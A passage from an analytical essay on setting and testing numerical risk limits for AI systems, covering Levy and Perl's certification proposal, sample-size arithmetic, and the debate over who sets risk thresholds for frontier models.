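The method is harder to apply to language models. When researchers simulated typing errors by changing random characters, the scores often failed the test for normality even after rescaling. Levy and Perl accept that the formal guarantee then no longer holds. They suggest either checking every possible variation, which is impractical for large systems, or redefining the domain until the scores look normal. The second option undermines the first stage, in which the authority is supposed to base the domain on how people will use the system, because a developer could exclude the conditions that cause trouble. Levy and Perl would require the certificate to list the excluded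 conditions, but the authority should also have to approve the change.

### Dividing the limit among failure types

Levy and Perl illustrate their proposal with an automatic emergency braking system, which uses a camera to detect pedestrians. They adopt aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours and treat it as a risk budget to divide among different conditions:

Σ ωᵢ · P(failure in condition i) ≤ δ

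Here ωᵢ is how often the car meets condition i. The paper names three conditions (glare, a scratched lens and random electronic noise) but gives no figures for them. The invented figures below show one way to divide the budget.

| Condition | Share of driving hours | Failures allowed per billion hours in that condition | Contribution to the total, per billion hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic noise | 100% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
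| Glare | 10% | 3 | 0.3 |
| Scratched lens | 1% | 30 | 0.3 |

The budget allows a higher failure rate in rare conditions, because a given rate there adds less to the total. It also gives engineers a separate limit for each condition. If the system exceeds only the limit for glare, they can retrain it on images with glare.

The union bound justifies adding the contributions, but the total covers only the conditions that somebody listed and tested. Scratches scatter light, so glare on a scratched lens may be much worse than either problem alone. If the two occur together in 0.1% of driving hours, and the system fails once in every 1,000 of those hours, the combination adds one failure per million driving hours, which is a thousand times the budget. The regulator could add a fourth row for this combination, but somebody has to think of it first, as in risk assessments of reactors.

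### Testing for one failure in a billion

Levy and Perl note that Hoeffding's inequality lets a developer calculate the number of samples in advance, but they don't carry out the calculation for their limit. With n samples, the chance that the true average exceeds the measured average by more than t is at most e^(−2nt²). For 99% confidence and a margin of one in a billion,

n = ln(100) / (2t²) = 4.6 / (2 × 10⁻¹⁸) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸

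At a limit of one failure in a billion, a computer that processed a million photographs a second would need about 73,000 years to run the test based on Hoeffding's inequality, so no developer could certify a system this way. A zero-failure test would need only about 4.6 billion photographs, which the same computer could process in 77 minutes. Hoeffding's inequality requires 500 million times as many because it does not use the fact that failures are rare. It has to hold even for a system that fails half the time, and the measured failure rate of such a system varies much more by chance. Levy and Perl warn that the inequality is conservative and could prevent developers from certifying safe systems.

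The zero-failure test requires photographs drawn independently from real driving, and collecting 4.6 billion of them would take far longer than processing them. The test also measures failures per photograph, while the limit is per hour, and the paper doesn't convert between the two. A camera that takes 30 photographs a second produces 108,000 an hour, so if misreading a single one counted as a failure, the limit per photograph would have to be about 1 in 100 trillion. The limit per photograph could be much looser if the brakes fail only when the system misreads many in a row, but the tester would then need to know how often errors come in long runs.

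The main evidence for RoMA's accuracy comes from small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, with about 300 neurons each, whose exact failure rates another program could calculate. RoMA's estimates differed from the exact figures by less than 1% and took under 16 minutes instead of hours. But an error of 1 in 100 is ten million times a limit of one in a billion. A tool that always reported zero failures would also be within one percentage point for any network that failed less than 1% of the time.

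In a test on text, RoMA estimated that a model would keep its answer after 94.44% of small changes, and the exact figure was 94.61%. This is good evidence that RoMA can measure failure rates of a few per cent. Nobody has shown that it can measure rates near one in a billion.

The braking example doesn't fill this gap, because Levy and Perl didn't test a real braking system. They call the example a proof of concept and list certifying a deployed system as one of the next steps.

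The one-in-a-billion figure also needs a better justification than its use in aviation, where it applies to failures that could each destroy an aircraft. Emergency braking is a backup for a human driver, so if it fails to detect a pedestrian, a collision usually follows only if the driver also fails to react. Converted at 25 miles per hour, the American road death rate for 2013 is about 270 deaths per billion hours of driving. A regulator might reasonably accept a much higher failure rate for a system that only assists the driver. The example also leaves out unnecessary braking, which can cause crashes.

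The two-stage design works just as well with other limits and tests. If a regulator allowed one failure in 1,000 emergencies, as British regulators did for the software at Sizewell B, about 4,600 independent tests without a failure would be enough to show with 99% confidence that a system met the limit. Setting the limit publicly before testing is the most valuable part of the proposal, and it seems practical for limits of this size.

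### Who should set the limit

Levy and Perl argue that neither engineers nor companies should choose δ, because the choice depends on how much harm society will accept. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, similarly consider regulators the most legitimate choice to set risk thresholds for the most capable models, though they encourage companies to experiment with their own in the meantime. In the Seoul commitments of May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, but they may define these by a model's capabilities instead of the probability of harm.

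A capability threshold might be set at the point where a model can guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus. A risk threshold limits the harm itself, for example by capping how much a model may add to the yearly chance of a deadly attack. Risk thresholds are more principled, because harm is what people care about, but risk is much harder to measure than capability. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend setting a risk threshold first, using it to help choose capability thresholds, and basing most decisions on the capability thresholds.

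Suppose the risk threshold is an added 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a deadly attack with a virus. If 100 people a year try to make such a weapon, and each has a one in a million chance of success without AI, the existing risk is about 1 in 10,000 per year. A model that doubles each person's chance of success would add the same amount again and reach the risk threshold, so the capability threshold is the ability to double that chance. Researchers can test for something like this by comparing how well beginners do related but harmless laboratory work with and without the model.

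The result depends on the assumed number of attempts. If 1,000 people try each year, the model may raise their chance of success by only 10%, which is much harder to detect in an experiment. But the calculation shows the reason for the threshold, and critics can challenge the figure of 100 attempts.

Koessler and colleagues also argue that fixing a risk threshold in advance makes it harder for a company to persuade itself that whatever risk it finds is acceptable. But the company may be tempted to lower its estimate of the risk instead, and a regulator that sets the threshold but leaves the estimate to the company would not prevent this. Someone outside the company should at least check the estimate, as METR did for part of Anthropic's February report.

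The limit can be a range instead of a single number. Koessler and colleagues cite Britain's nuclear rules, under which a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. In between, operators must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. A range suits AI better than a single limit because two estimates of the same risk, both made in good faith, can easily differ by a factor of ten. Britain's government could also use this familiar model to fill the first gap on the committee's list.

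### Whether anyone can set one yet

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has suggested limiting the chance that AI causes human extinction to one in 100 million per year. With about 8 billion people alive, this corresponds to an average of 80 deaths a year. Each person's risk would be one-fiftieth of the American goal for sudden deaths among people who live near a nuclear plant. The limit doesn't seem excessively strict, particularly as the average leaves out everyone who would have been born later.

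The extinction risk people will accept depends heavily on what they expect to gain. If AI would save a million lives a year, someone who counted only deaths among people now alive could accept an extinction risk of up to 1 in 8,000 per year, which is more than 10,000 times Russell's limit. Someone who also counted future generations would set a much lower limit. These two people could agree on the size of the risk and still disagree about whether to accept it, which is a reason to leave the choice to an accountable government.

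Nobody can test a system against Russell's limit directly. By the rule of three, supporting it from experience alone would take 300 million years without an extinction. Any estimate would have to come from a model of how AI might cause extinction, and that model could be wrong. A regulator who demanded convincing evidence would at present have to refuse every highly capable system. Some people would welcome that result, while others would conclude that the limit is useless.

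Sceptics of quantification think regulators lack the tools even for less ambitious limits. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised a federal proposal in June for relying on evaluation methods and measures of loss of control that don't yet exist. It expected them to take years to develop, and warned that Congress might override state laws before the replacement was ready. Koessler and colleagues also regard current estimates of AI risk as highly unreliable, so they want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them.

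When risk estimates are unreliable, a regulator has good reason not to approve a system merely because its estimated risk is just below the limit. The regulator could require the estimate to be below the limit by at least the likely error, or require safeguards that would work even if the estimate were wrong.

The objection is weaker for failures that are frequent enough to measure. A regulator could already require that fewer than 1 in 1,000 of a medical chatbot's conversations contain dangerous advice, and check this with a random sample of recent ones. For catastrophes, a government can set a limit on acceptable risk before anyone can measure that risk, and require developers who can't show that they meet the limit to say so openly.
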